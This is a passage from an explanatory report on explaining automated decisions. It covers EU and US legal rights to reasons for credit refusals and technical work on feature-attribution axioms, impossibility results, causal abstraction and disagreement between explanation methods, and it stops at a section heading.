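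The words "actually applied" require an explanation to be faithful, which rules out a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. But the Court did not say how to measure faithfulness or how close an approximation must be. The Vienna court had asked whether information is "meaningful" only if the person can verify that the decision rested on it. The Court answered this together with other questions and created no separate right to verify the explanation. People can check the accuracy of their own data under a different part of Article 15.

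Under this judgment, the bank should tell the refused applicant that it used his debt, late payments and address, and perhaps that he would have passed with debt of at most 30% of his income. He also has a right to a copy of his data, which would show the outdated figure of 38%. The bank could probably keep the exact formula secret.

If a company says that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the applicant may see. The authority or court can therefore compare the explanation with the formula even if the applicant never sees it. The Court rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

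These rights mainly concern decisions that nobody meaningfully reviews. A lender can't avoid them by buying scores from another company, because the Court held in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023) that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. But Article 22 does not apply if a loan officer really weighs each case.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, was meant to cover many such cases. Its *Article 86* applies when an organisation bases a decision, even one that is not fully automated, on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must also have legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

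Article 86 requires the organisation that uses the system to give the person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It does not specify a method and, unlike the GDPR judgment, does not mention what the system "actually applied". It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation.

It is uncertain whether anyone can use Article 86 against a bank yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The amendment postponed the main high-risk duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027.

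The amending text from the Council of the European Union (2026) postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III but does not amend Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. According to a law firm's alert, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provisions that the Omnibus did not postpone apply from 2 August 2026. On that reading, Article 86 has applied since then.

However, Article 6(2), which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. A bank could argue that no Annex III system is legally "high-risk" until December 2027, so nobody can claim an explanation of these systems' output before then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which already lists the systems.

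The bank has a stronger argument under the amended Article 111(2). For high-risk systems already in use before the Chapter III duties begin, the Act applies to the organisations using them only if the design changes significantly after that date, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private bank that keeps its present model might therefore never owe an explanation under Article 86. The Omnibus did not change Article 86's date but probably delayed most of its practical effect. An applicant refused in December 2026 would be unwise to rely on Article 86 unless a court decides otherwise.

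He may also not know there is anything to ask about. Article 26(11) requires organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make decisions about them, but Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* records that this duty has a grace period.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, require them to give a rejected applicant the specific principal reasons, either straight away or on request, whether a person or a program made the decision. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

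Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. This is also a standard of faithfulness, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The bank could write "place of residence" without further explanation, which would not satisfy Vredenburgh's demand for the reasons behind a rule.

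The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied these duties to machine learning in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which said that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. The circular also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. That requirement was probably the closest that federal guidance came to requiring a test of faithfulness. A second circular, 2023-03, told lenders not to tick the nearest reason on a sample form if it was not the real one.

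The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. According to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the withdrawal notice says the decision is "not necessarily final", but that the Bureau should not enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime. The withdrawal did not change ECOA or Regulation B, so lenders still owe specific and accurate reasons, but they no longer have current guidance from the Bureau on checking the explanations of a complex model.

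The CFPB then revised Regulation B in April 2026. The National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* does not list the duty to give reasons among the core changes. But the revision limits how an applicant can use those reasons, because Regulation B no longer recognises discrimination claims that rest only on a rule's unequal effects. If most residents of district D belong to one ethnic minority, the ten-point deduction now breaches Regulation B only if the bank designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of their ethnicity.

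The revision took effect on 21 July 2026. Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that claims about unequal effects remain possible for home loans under the Fair Housing Act, and that state laws are unaffected. An explanation that mentions the district could therefore support a claim over a mortgage. Under ECOA, it could support a claim over a car loan only if the applicant can prove that the bank intended to discriminate.

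Some American rules concern the records a lender used rather than its reasons for refusing credit. A lender must name any outside company whose report contributed to a refusal, as PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains. The applicant's rights therefore depend partly on where the lender got its information. If the outdated car loan came from such a report, he would know where to dispute it.

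Colorado will go further from 1 January 2027. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), banks will have to disclose that they use AI in decisions affecting customers, show customers all the data used to refuse them a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. The applicant could then find the outdated debt figure even if nobody explained the model to him. The state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that count loan servicing and debt collection as financial services (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026).

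### Two permitted methods, two lists of reasons

Regulation B requires lenders to give the principal reasons but does not prescribe a method for finding them. For credit scores, its official commentary describes two acceptable methods. The lender may identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants at or just above the pass mark, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either method.

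The refused applicant scored 42 out of 100. Suppose applicants near the pass mark score 51 on average and all applicants score 65, with points lost as follows:

| Factor | Applicant's loss | Average loss near the pass mark | Difference | Average loss, all applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 38 | 32 | 6 | 26 | 12 |
| Late payments | 10 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Living in D | 10 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
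| Total | 58 | 49 | 9 | 35 | 23 |

If the bank gives two reasons, they will be debt and late payments if it compares the applicant with others near the pass mark, but debt and place of residence if it compares him with all applicants. In this example, most applicants near the pass mark also live in D, so the ten points he loses for living there hardly distinguish him from them. The more a deduction pushes one district's residents down towards the pass mark, the less likely this comparison is to reveal it.

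Because the formula only adds up points, the differences in the table are also the sizes of the Shapley values when the comparison group is the reference and the features are treated as independent. The choice of reference therefore determines whether the applicant learns that his address was a principal reason. Requiring accuracy doesn't settle which reference to use, because both lists describe the same formula correctly, each relative to its own comparison group.

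The bank could avoid the problem here by listing all three factors. With a hundred factors it would have to choose, and the commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. Both methods also assume that each factor has its own score. In a neural network, the effect of debt may depend on income and age, so the bank must first use an attribution method to divide the output among the factors, which adds further choices. Even the same method may produce different reasons when applied to another model that predicts equally well.

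### A sentence based partly on a secret score

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided how much a defendant may learn about a risk score used in sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, though he denied taking part in the shooting. His pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk, and the trial judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison. The company that sold COMPAS treated the weights of its factors as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could see how COMPAS had calculated the scores.

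Loomis argued that this violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information. The court disagreed, saying that he could check his questionnaire answers and the public records of his criminal history, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. Those checks would help a defendant find a typing error, but not a mistake in how the formula treated a correct entry.

The court did limit how judges may use COMPAS: they may not let the score determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must give other reasons for the sentence. Any pre-sentence report that includes a score must warn the judge that the weights are secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool for Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised concerns about how it classifies minority offenders.

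Loomis was therefore entitled to check his data but not to an explanation of how the model used them, so the court set no standard for how faithful such an explanation must be. Warnings may make a judge more cautious, but she can't work out from them how far to discount a particular score. The decision binds only Wisconsin's courts, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2017. The Court of Justice later took the opposite approach to trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, requiring an official to examine the secret material before deciding whether the person may see it.

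### Explanations from an interested party

Almost all these rules leave the explanation to the organisation that made the decision or the company that produced the score. This gives the bank a conflict of interest that its engineer doesn't have, because a true explanation that leads to a lawsuit costs the bank more than a false one that nobody challenges.

The bank can benefit from this without lying. If both lists in the table are lawful, it can choose the comparison that leaves out the district. If the law allows a counterfactual, it can choose one that omits the address, although the EU judgment also requires the bank to make clear which data it used. An honest employee who tries several methods may also stop at the first one that gives a comfortable answer. The applicant sees only one explanation of one decision and cannot know what the other methods would have shown.

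The bank can also give a false explanation instead of choosing among true ones. In experiments, Aïvodji and colleagues (2019) and Slack and colleagues (2020) produced harmless-looking explanations for biased models, but they did not measure how often companies do this. In the Vienna case, the court suspected that Dun & Bradstreet's information was wrong, but the judgment does not establish whether this was deliberate. CK had reason to be suspicious because a good score was hard to reconcile with the refusal of a €10 contract. If the company had blamed her address, the explanation would not have looked odd, even if it was false.

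### Access for regulators and independent audits

The usual proposal is to let someone without a stake in the result examine the model. The GDPR empowers data-protection authorities to obtain all the personal data and other information they need for their work. An authority with access to the bank's model could find the ten-point deduction by changing only the address on test applications, even if the bank had given applicants an unfaithful explanation or none at all.

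The Council of the European Union's amending text gives the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for AI, wider powers over the systems it supervises. The Office can order companies to give it access to their systems, explain them and keep relevant records. It can also appoint independent experts and auditors. Companies that supply incorrect or misleading information face fines, which makes it riskier to give a convenient but inaccurate explanation. These powers would not normally cover a bank's own scoring model, because the Office mainly supervises systems built on general-purpose models. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents about a bank's model through the authority that supervises it.

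PYMNTS reports that the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. Examiners can look across thousands of loans for patterns that no applicant could see.

Private auditors can examine more companies than regulators can, but an auditor whom the bank chooses and pays shares some of the bank's incentives. The auditor also has to be able to query the model to run her own tests. If she sees only a summary of the bank's tests, she has to trust the bank. The bank also has to keep old versions of the model and the data they received, so that she knows she is testing the version that refused the applicant.

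Regulators could make it harder for the bank to pick a convenient explanation by requiring it to choose and publish its method and comparison group before it sees the results. The bank then couldn't switch lists for each applicant, but it could still choose to compare applicants with those near the pass mark because it expects that comparison to hide the district's influence. A regulator that wanted to prescribe a method would need grounds for preferring it to others, and the accuracy requirements in the GDPR judgment and Regulation B don't provide them.

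## What proofs show about comparing methods

A regulator who wanted to prescribe one explanation method would need a reason to prefer it, and some researchers look for that reason in mathematics. They state axioms, which are properties that any sensible attribution should have, and prove which methods satisfy them. A proof covers every model at once and doesn't require knowing the right explanation in advance. Sundararajan and colleagues chose an axiomatic approach because no experimental test they could think of distinguished a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from the effects of unnatural inputs.

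### Five axioms

Let φᵢ(f) be the number that a method gives feature i when it explains model f at input x, compared with the reference x′. Five axioms come up most often:

- Completeness, also called efficiency: Σᵢ φᵢ(f) = f(x) − f(x′).
- Dummy: if f does not depend on feature i, then φᵢ(f) = 0.
- Symmetry: if swapping features i and j never changes f, and xᵢ = xⱼ and x′ᵢ = x′ⱼ, then φᵢ(f) = φⱼ(f).
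- Linearity: φᵢ(αf + βg) = αφᵢ(f) + βφᵢ(g).
- Implementation invariance: if f(z) = g(z) for every input z, then φᵢ(f) = φᵢ(g).

Completeness matters to anyone who uses the numbers as amounts, for example to say how much of an insurance premium comes from each feature. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) points out that linearity suits models combined by voting. If a bank averages the scores of two models, the explanation of the average should be the average of the two explanations. Implementation invariance is less obviously desirable, because two networks can compute the same function by different steps, and an engineer repairing one of them may need to know those steps.

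The gradient and occlusion both fail completeness, as the example a · b² showed. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with a fixed reference satisfy all five axioms but still give different results. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists further axioms, two of which hold for only one of the two methods.

Demand monotonicity requires that if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it never lowers that feature's share. Integrated Gradients violates this for f = x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂), with f = 0 at the reference (0, 0). When x₂ stays at 1 and x₁ goes from 1 to 3, the output rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The Shapley value of x₁ rises from 0.25 to 0.375, but its Integrated Gradients share falls from 0.25 to about 0.19.

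Proportionality requires that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero, each feature's share is proportional to its value. For f = (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 3), the output is 64, so the shares should be 16 and 48. Integrated Gradients gives exactly these, while Shapley gives 19 and 45. An engineer who cares about one of these properties has reason to choose the method that satisfies it, but the proofs don't establish which property she should care about.

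### Shapley's uniqueness theorem

Let v(S) be the output when only the features in S are present, shifted so that v(∅) = 0. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proved that exactly one rule for dividing the total among the features satisfies completeness, dummy, symmetry and linearity for every v. This rule, now called the Shapley value, gives each feature the average change in v when it is added, taken over all orders of adding the features.

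*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) gives a short proof. It starts with games in which v(S) is 1 if S contains every feature in some set T, and 0 otherwise. Features outside T are dummies, so they get 0. Features in T are interchangeable and their values must sum to 1, so each gets 1/|T|. Every other v is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines its attributions. For example, the larger of two on-off features is the game for {a}, plus the game for {b}, minus the game for {a, b}. When both are on, a gets 1 + 0 − 1/2 = 1/2, and so does b.

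Integrated Gradients is not a counterexample, because v records outputs only with each feature fully present or fully absent, and Integrated Gradients also uses the values in between. It has its own uniqueness proofs, including four from Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, but Sarpong and Commey note that each of them fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

The bigger difficulty is that Shapley's theorem starts from v, while the engineer starts from f. To get v she has to decide what "absent" means, and there are three common definitions:

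- Single reference: v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest)
- Interventional, or marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]
- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Each definition produces its own v, and each v has exactly one Shapley value, so uniqueness is no reason to prefer one definition over another. Sundararajan and Najmi say this makes the uniqueness result "meaningless", which is a little strong, since the theorem does determine how to divide the credit once somebody has chosen v.

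The interventional and conditional versions agree if the features are independent. If the features are correlated, the conditional version can give credit to an unused feature, as it did to feature a in the model that computes only b². The dummy axiom still holds for v, but not for f, the model that the engineer wants to understand.

Sundararajan and Najmi studied a linear model that predicts the progress of diabetes. The model used only three of its ten features, yet the conditional version, computed from the training data, gave non-zero credit to the other seven. If a patient shares no feature value with any other patient in the data, learning any one value identifies the patient, so whichever feature comes first in the order gets all the credit. Each feature comes first equally often, so all ten get equal credit. The analyst can avoid this by treating similar values as equal, but then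 she has to choose how similar they must be.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the interventional version is right because dropping a feature is an intervention on the model's input, not an observation about the data. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both the interventional and conditional versions. The interventional version uses unrealistic inputs, and the conditional version needs a further model of how the features are related. The dispute continues, with *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describing the conditional version as standard and leaving the interventional one aside.

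*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) treats the choice as a matter of purpose rather than correctness, and adds a causal version, in which a new job also changes the applicant's income. That seems right, because the marginal version suits the engineer, while the applicant might prefer the causal version when planning what to change, if the causes are known.

### Equivalent methods and different neighbourhoods

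Some methods that look unrelated compute the same thing. Besides the link between Kernel SHAP and Shapley values, Sarpong and Commey report that DeepLIFT with its "rescale" rule approaches Integrated Gradients as the difference between input and reference shrinks. Integrated Gradients is the same as the Aumann–Shapley method, an older rule from economics for sharing costs. When two equivalent methods agree, an engineer may learn that the software works but learns nothing more about the model.

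Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe eight methods as one procedure. Each finds the simple model h that minimises

E[ℓ(f, h, x, ξ)]

where ξ is a random disturbance of the input x and ℓ measures how badly h imitates f on the disturbed input. In all eight, h is a weighted sum of the features. The methods differ only in the disturbance, which defines the neighbourhood, and in the loss ℓ:

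| Method | Disturbance | What h has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gaussian noise, shrinking to nothing | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad (a gradient averaged over noisy copies) | Gaussian noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME (LIME with continuous noise) | Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| Integrated Gradients | Scaling the input by a random factor from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient × input | Scaling by a factor close to 1 | Slopes |
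| LIME | Switching features off, with more weight near the input | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Switching features off, with Shapley's weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Switching one feature at a time | Outputs |

A model with one feature shows how much the neighbourhood matters. Let g(x) = 4x − 3x². It rises from 0 at x = 0 to 4/3 at x = 2/3, then falls to 1 at x = 1. The gradient at x = 1 is −2, which describes the function only close to that point. Integrated Gradients with reference 0 gives 1, the average slope from 0 to 1.

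Every straight line is off from g by at least 0.375 somewhere on that stretch. The line that touches the curve at x = 1 fits well nearby but is off by 3 at x = 0. Han and colleagues prove that, in general, however well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the smallest worst error that any simple model could achieve over all inputs. They call this a "no free lunch theorem" and conclude that it is futile to look for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood.

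They advise preferring methods that recover the model exactly when it is itself simple enough. This is a reasonable minimum requirement, but meeting it is little evidence of how well a method explains a complicated model. The framework also doesn't cover DeepLIFT or Grad-CAM, a popular method for drawing heatmaps. Nor does it cover LIME as published when the model takes continuous inputs and the surrogate takes on-off ones.

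Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, show where such differences disappear. Among methods that explain the same kind of thing, they trace disagreement to how each method treats interactions between features and how it treats correlations. One of their examples is

f = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄

where X₁ averages 0 and X₂ is −1 or 1 with equal probability. Suppose X₁ = 2 and X₂ = 1. Under the marginal definition, adding X₁ first contributes 0, because the unknown X₂ averages out. Adding it last contributes 6, and the Shapley value is 3. If the comparison includes only cases with X₂ = 1, the term becomes 3X₁ and all three results are 6.

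Herbinger and colleagues therefore divide the inputs into regions where interactions or correlations matter less, and explain each region separately. If methods agree inside a region, the choice of method hardly matters there, but their agreement doesn't show that the region was the right one for the question.

### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

Like g, the simpler model f(x) = x outputs 0 at the reference x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1. Since x is the only feature, every complete method must give it an attribution of 1 in both models. But a small increase in x from 1 raises f, whose slope there is 1, and lowers g, whose slope there is −2. At x = 1.1, f is 1.1 and g is 0.77. If x were income, an applicant could not learn from the attribution whether earning slightly more would help.

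No rule for turning attributions into answers to the question "Does raising x raise the output?" can do better than a coin toss on average across f and g. The attribution is 1 for both functions, so any rule answers "yes" with the same probability p for both. It is right about f with probability p and right about g with probability 1 − p, which average to 1/2.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Bilodeau and colleagues, proves that any complete and linear attribution method, such as Integrated Gradients or SHAP, can fail to improve on random guessing about a model's behaviour. The result holds if the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily meet.

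When a model has many features, completeness fixes only the sum of their attributions, so linearity matters too. If the model adds up a separate function of each feature, then linearity, dummy and completeness together give each feature an attribution equal to the change in its own function. The attribution is therefore the same whether f or g is used in the sum.

The theorem shows that these methods can fail on some models, but not that they fail on all of them. If the engineer knows that her model is linear, she can divide a feature's share by xᵢ − x′ᵢ to get the exact slope. The theorem also assumes completeness. The plain gradient isn't complete, and it differs between f and g at x = 1. But it only describes small changes. The slope of −2 suggests that lowering x raises g, yet at x = 0.2 the output has fallen to 0.68.

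The theorem is about attribution methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, which are compatible requirements. It shows that the step from an attribution to a conclusion about behaviour can fail. Integrated Gradients and SHAP agree completely about f and g, for example, but the engineer still can't tell which model she has. Later accounts can give the wrong impression, as when Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, so that disagreement between methods is unavoidable.

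### Stating the question first

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely. Once the engineer has done that, running the model many times can work better than a complicated attribution method. Suppose she wants to know whether an extra $1,000 of income ever lowers the score of applicants like this one. She can draw 100 similar applications at random, raise the income in each and compare the scores. If the increase lowers the score for 5% of such applications, the chance that none of her 100 shows a drop is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

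The theorem is a strong argument against using SHAP to answer a question that a few hundred queries would settle. The argument is weaker when nobody knows what to ask, as with the source tags in the horse pictures. A heatmap may still suggest a useful test, but the theorem shows that a developer should run the test before believing the suggestion, which the applicant usually can't do.

### Proofs about simple models, correlated features and counterfactuals

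Feature attributions can also fail for simple models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, which separate weights can't represent. A similar problem arises with the product of two on-off features. Switching on either one alone adds 0, so each weight would have to be 0, but switching on both adds 1. The paper also proves a positive result for attributions that score groups of features, which would give the pair in this example a score of 1.

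In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) claim that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that one is nearly a multiple of another. This is plausible because retraining can shift a model's reliance from one near-copy to the other, which would change a faithful ranking. They checked 305 theorems by computer, but this only confirms that the conclusions follow from the definitions. They propose averaging SHAP values over several models, but an applicant refused by one particular model needs an explanation of that model's decision.

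Feature attribution is not the only target. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, also cover counterfactuals and anchors, which are rules that hold a prediction in place. They start with all the models that someone considers possible and keep those with the right output for the input in question. From these they keep the ones that would also have the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if

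Rad(F_explain) < Rad(F_predict)

where F_predict is the larger set, F_explain is the smaller one, and Rad is Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the functions in a set can fit random labels.

By this definition, gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and so are SHAP and anchors if it could be any decision tree. Suppose the bank tells the refused applicant that he would have scored 50, and passed, with debt at 30% of his income. If he knows nothing else about the model, he can't infer that 29% would also have been enough. But if the bank guaranteed that one percentage point of debt never moves the score by more than two points, he would know that his score at 29% would be at least 48. Günther and colleagues prove that counterfactuals become informative under limits like this. SHAP becomes informative for shallow trees, and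 gradients for functions whose slopes and curvature are small. Another remedy is to make the explanation cover a region, such as "any debt up to 30%".

The paper is right that a local explanation supports no general rule unless the developer adds a guarantee. But it goes too far in saying that explanations of black boxes otherwise provide no tangible information "whatsoever". A gradient gives the slope at one point, and a counterfactual gives one real alternative, which may be all that someone asked for. The paper's definition measures whether an explanation narrows down the model as a whole. The paper also says it is hard to imagine that current methods would be appropriate under Article 86 of the AI Act, although no court has decided this.

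*Explainable AI needs formalization* applies a different standard, that a method should give no importance to suppressor variables, and nearly every family of methods fails it. Suppressor variables are features that have no statistical association with the label but help a model cancel out noise. Suppose x₁ is the signal plus noise and x₂ is the noise alone. The best model is x₁ − x₂, although x₂ alone predicts nothing. LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations can all give importance to x₂. This is correct for the engineer, because the model uses x₂ and would get worse without it. It is an error only if someone reads the explanation as showing which features are associated with the label.

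### A choice of assumptions or a common causal standard

Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. The proofs support this conclusion for attributions that follow their definitions. It also extends to counterfactuals, where someone has to choose the distance measure. It is less convincing for claims about what happens inside a network. For example, a claim that a network adds two numbers and stores the result in a certain group of neurons may be wrong regardless of which axioms one prefers.

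Geiger and colleagues propose a common standard for such claims in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which they offer as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. An explanation, on this view, is a small algorithm with a map from its variables to parts of the network. To test it, a researcher uses activation patching, copying one part's activations from a run on one input, the source, into a run on another, the base. She then makes the matching replacement in the algorithm. The explanation is exactly right if

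network output after the swap = algorithm output after the swap

for every base, every source and every variable.

Suppose a network adds x, y and z, and an engineer thinks that a group of neurons h holds x + y. To test this, she runs the network on the base input (1, 2, 3) but sets h to the value it takes on the source input (4, 4, 4). If she is right, the network will output (4 + 4) + 3 = 11. If h holds y + z instead, it will output 1 + (4 + 4) = 9. With the source input (4, 5, 6), the output would be 12 in both cases, so one swap that gives the predicted output proves little.

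*Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), a survey, describes causal abstraction as a unified framework that formalises various methods. A circuit diagram can serve as the algorithm, and a sparse autoencoder's feature can serve as one of its variables. A successful probe is not enough, because probing involves no swap.

A researcher running a causal test has to decide which inputs to swap and, because real explanations rarely match the network perfectly, how much error to allow. She also has to limit which maps between the explanation and the network she accepts, because a sufficiently complicated map could do the computation that she credits to the network. More than one explanation can pass the test. "The network adds three numbers" and "the network adds x and y first" may both be true, just as Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can both be correct summaries of one function.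 The test can reject a false claim about the network, but it can't show which of several true claims an engineer needs.

The standard is also easier to apply to some families of methods than to others. Occlusion and counterfactual explanations already describe changes to the input, so a researcher can test them directly. The influence of a training record is also causal, but testing it requires removing the record and retraining the model, which no swap inside the trained network can imitate. To test a model's stated reason, such as "because the debt is high", a researcher first has to decide which change to the input or the activations would prove it false.

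## How often explanations disagree, and how people choose among them

Two methods can give different attributions for one model without either being wrong. The engineer could accept this if the differences were rare or affected only minor features. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often such differences occur. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree.

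### Different methods on one model

All but one of the data scientists said they can't compare the numbers from different methods directly, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things. Instead, they look at which features rank highest (21 of 25), whether a feature counts for or against the outcome (19), and the order of the top features (18). One data scientist had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy contributed to a loan being refused and another in which it counted against refusal.

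Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The simplest is

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

Suppose one of the engineer's methods ranks debt first, late payments second and income third, while the other ranks postcode first, debt second and income third. With k = 3, two features appear in both lists, so feature agreement is 2/3. Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position, and only income qualifies, so it is 1/3. If income counts for the applicant in one list and against him in the other, sign agreement is also 1/3. Signed rank agreement, which requires the same position and the same sign, is then 0. The remaining two measures compare the order of features that the user selects, such as salary and credit score.

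The same pair of lists can therefore score anything from 0 to 2/3. The scores also depend on the number of features. Two random top-five lists share half their entries on average when drawn from ten features, but a twentieth when drawn from a hundred. A feature agreement of 0.5 would be no better than chance with ten features but far above chance with a hundred.

The team applied the measures to six methods, eight models and four datasets. The methods often disagreed, whatever the kind of model or data.

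Herbinger and colleagues have since tested how much disagreement disappears when the engineer explains different groups of cases separately. They trained three kinds of model to predict hourly bicycle rentals from ten features, such as temperature and time of day. They compared pairs of methods that differ only in how far they count interactions between features, or only in whether they take correlations into account. Rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so an average over all days describes neither pattern well. A single split of the data, for example into working and non-working days, left between 21% and 42% of the original disagreement. Three levels of splits, which give at most eight groups, left between 2% and 16%. The team measured these figures on test data it had not used to choose the splits.

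Herbinger and colleagues define disagreement as differences that arise from how methods handle interactions and correlations, so their result doesn't show that these cause nearly all disagreement in practice. They don't measure other causes, such as the width of LIME's neighbourhood. They also warn that if a feature's effect changes smoothly, the engineer may need so many groups that the explanation becomes hard to read. Still, if her two lists agree once she separates the districts, she has learned that the model treats debt or income differently from one district to another.

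Explanations can disagree even when they come from the same method. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) trained a neural network to mark water in satellite radar images of floods, then explained it by occlusion with different settings. They covered patches of three sizes, some square and some following the outlines in the image, and filled them in five ways.

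Water usually looks dark on radar. When the team filled a patch with the darkest value in the data, the maps showed dry land contributing most to the prediction. When they used the average value of dry land, water supported the prediction in some groups of images and counted against it in others. When they shuffled the pixels within each patch, the maps highlighted the shoreline. Patch size mattered too. A large square over a narrow river also covers the banks, so its score combines the effects of both.

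These maps show how the same network responds to different changes to the image, so they don't contradict each other even though they appear to. Filling a patch with the darkest value roughly simulates water, and filling it with the average land value simulates land. Shuffling keeps the brightness values but destroys their arrangement. Someone who saw only one map, labelled "importance", could not tell which change had been made.

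### When methods agree

Three of the five ways of filling a patch gave similar maps: the average land value, a random value based on the surrounding pixels, and a patch from another image. This agreement did not guarantee that the maps were accurate. Schlegel and Hänsch tested them by deleting parts of each image, starting with the parts ranked most important. If a map was right, the water prediction should have fallen sharply at the start. In three of the five groups of images, it declined only slightly at first and fell sharply once the deletion reached the water, which all three maps had ranked low.

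The three procedures probably agreed because they were nearly the same. Most of the dataset is dry land, so a random patch or a random nearby value usually resembles land too.

The deletion test is not conclusive either. When the team deleted regions by adding random noise, the network misclassified the deleted regions as water, so they instead replaced water with the average land value and land with the average water value. Replacing water with land tends to remove water from the prediction, so the test may favour maps that rank water highly. The evidence that all three maps missed the decisive regions is suggestive, but it would be stronger if several deletion methods gave the same result.

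Agreement between methods is stronger evidence that they are right when they make their mistakes independently. Suppose each of two methods picks the feature that a model relies on most in 70% of cases, and otherwise picks one of nine other features at random. If their mistakes are independent, both are right in 49% of cases and both make the same mistake in 1% (0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 9), so when they agree, they are right 98% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they always agree, but are right only 70% of the time. Real methods fall between these extremes, since many of them share a reference input, a way of filling in missing features or a formula.

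Developers can also produce agreement deliberately. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control, during training, how much explanation methods disagree about a model. This could be an improvement if it leads to a simpler model, because many methods agree on a model that just adds up weighted features. But agreement is less useful as evidence when training rewarded it.

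### Different models with the same prediction

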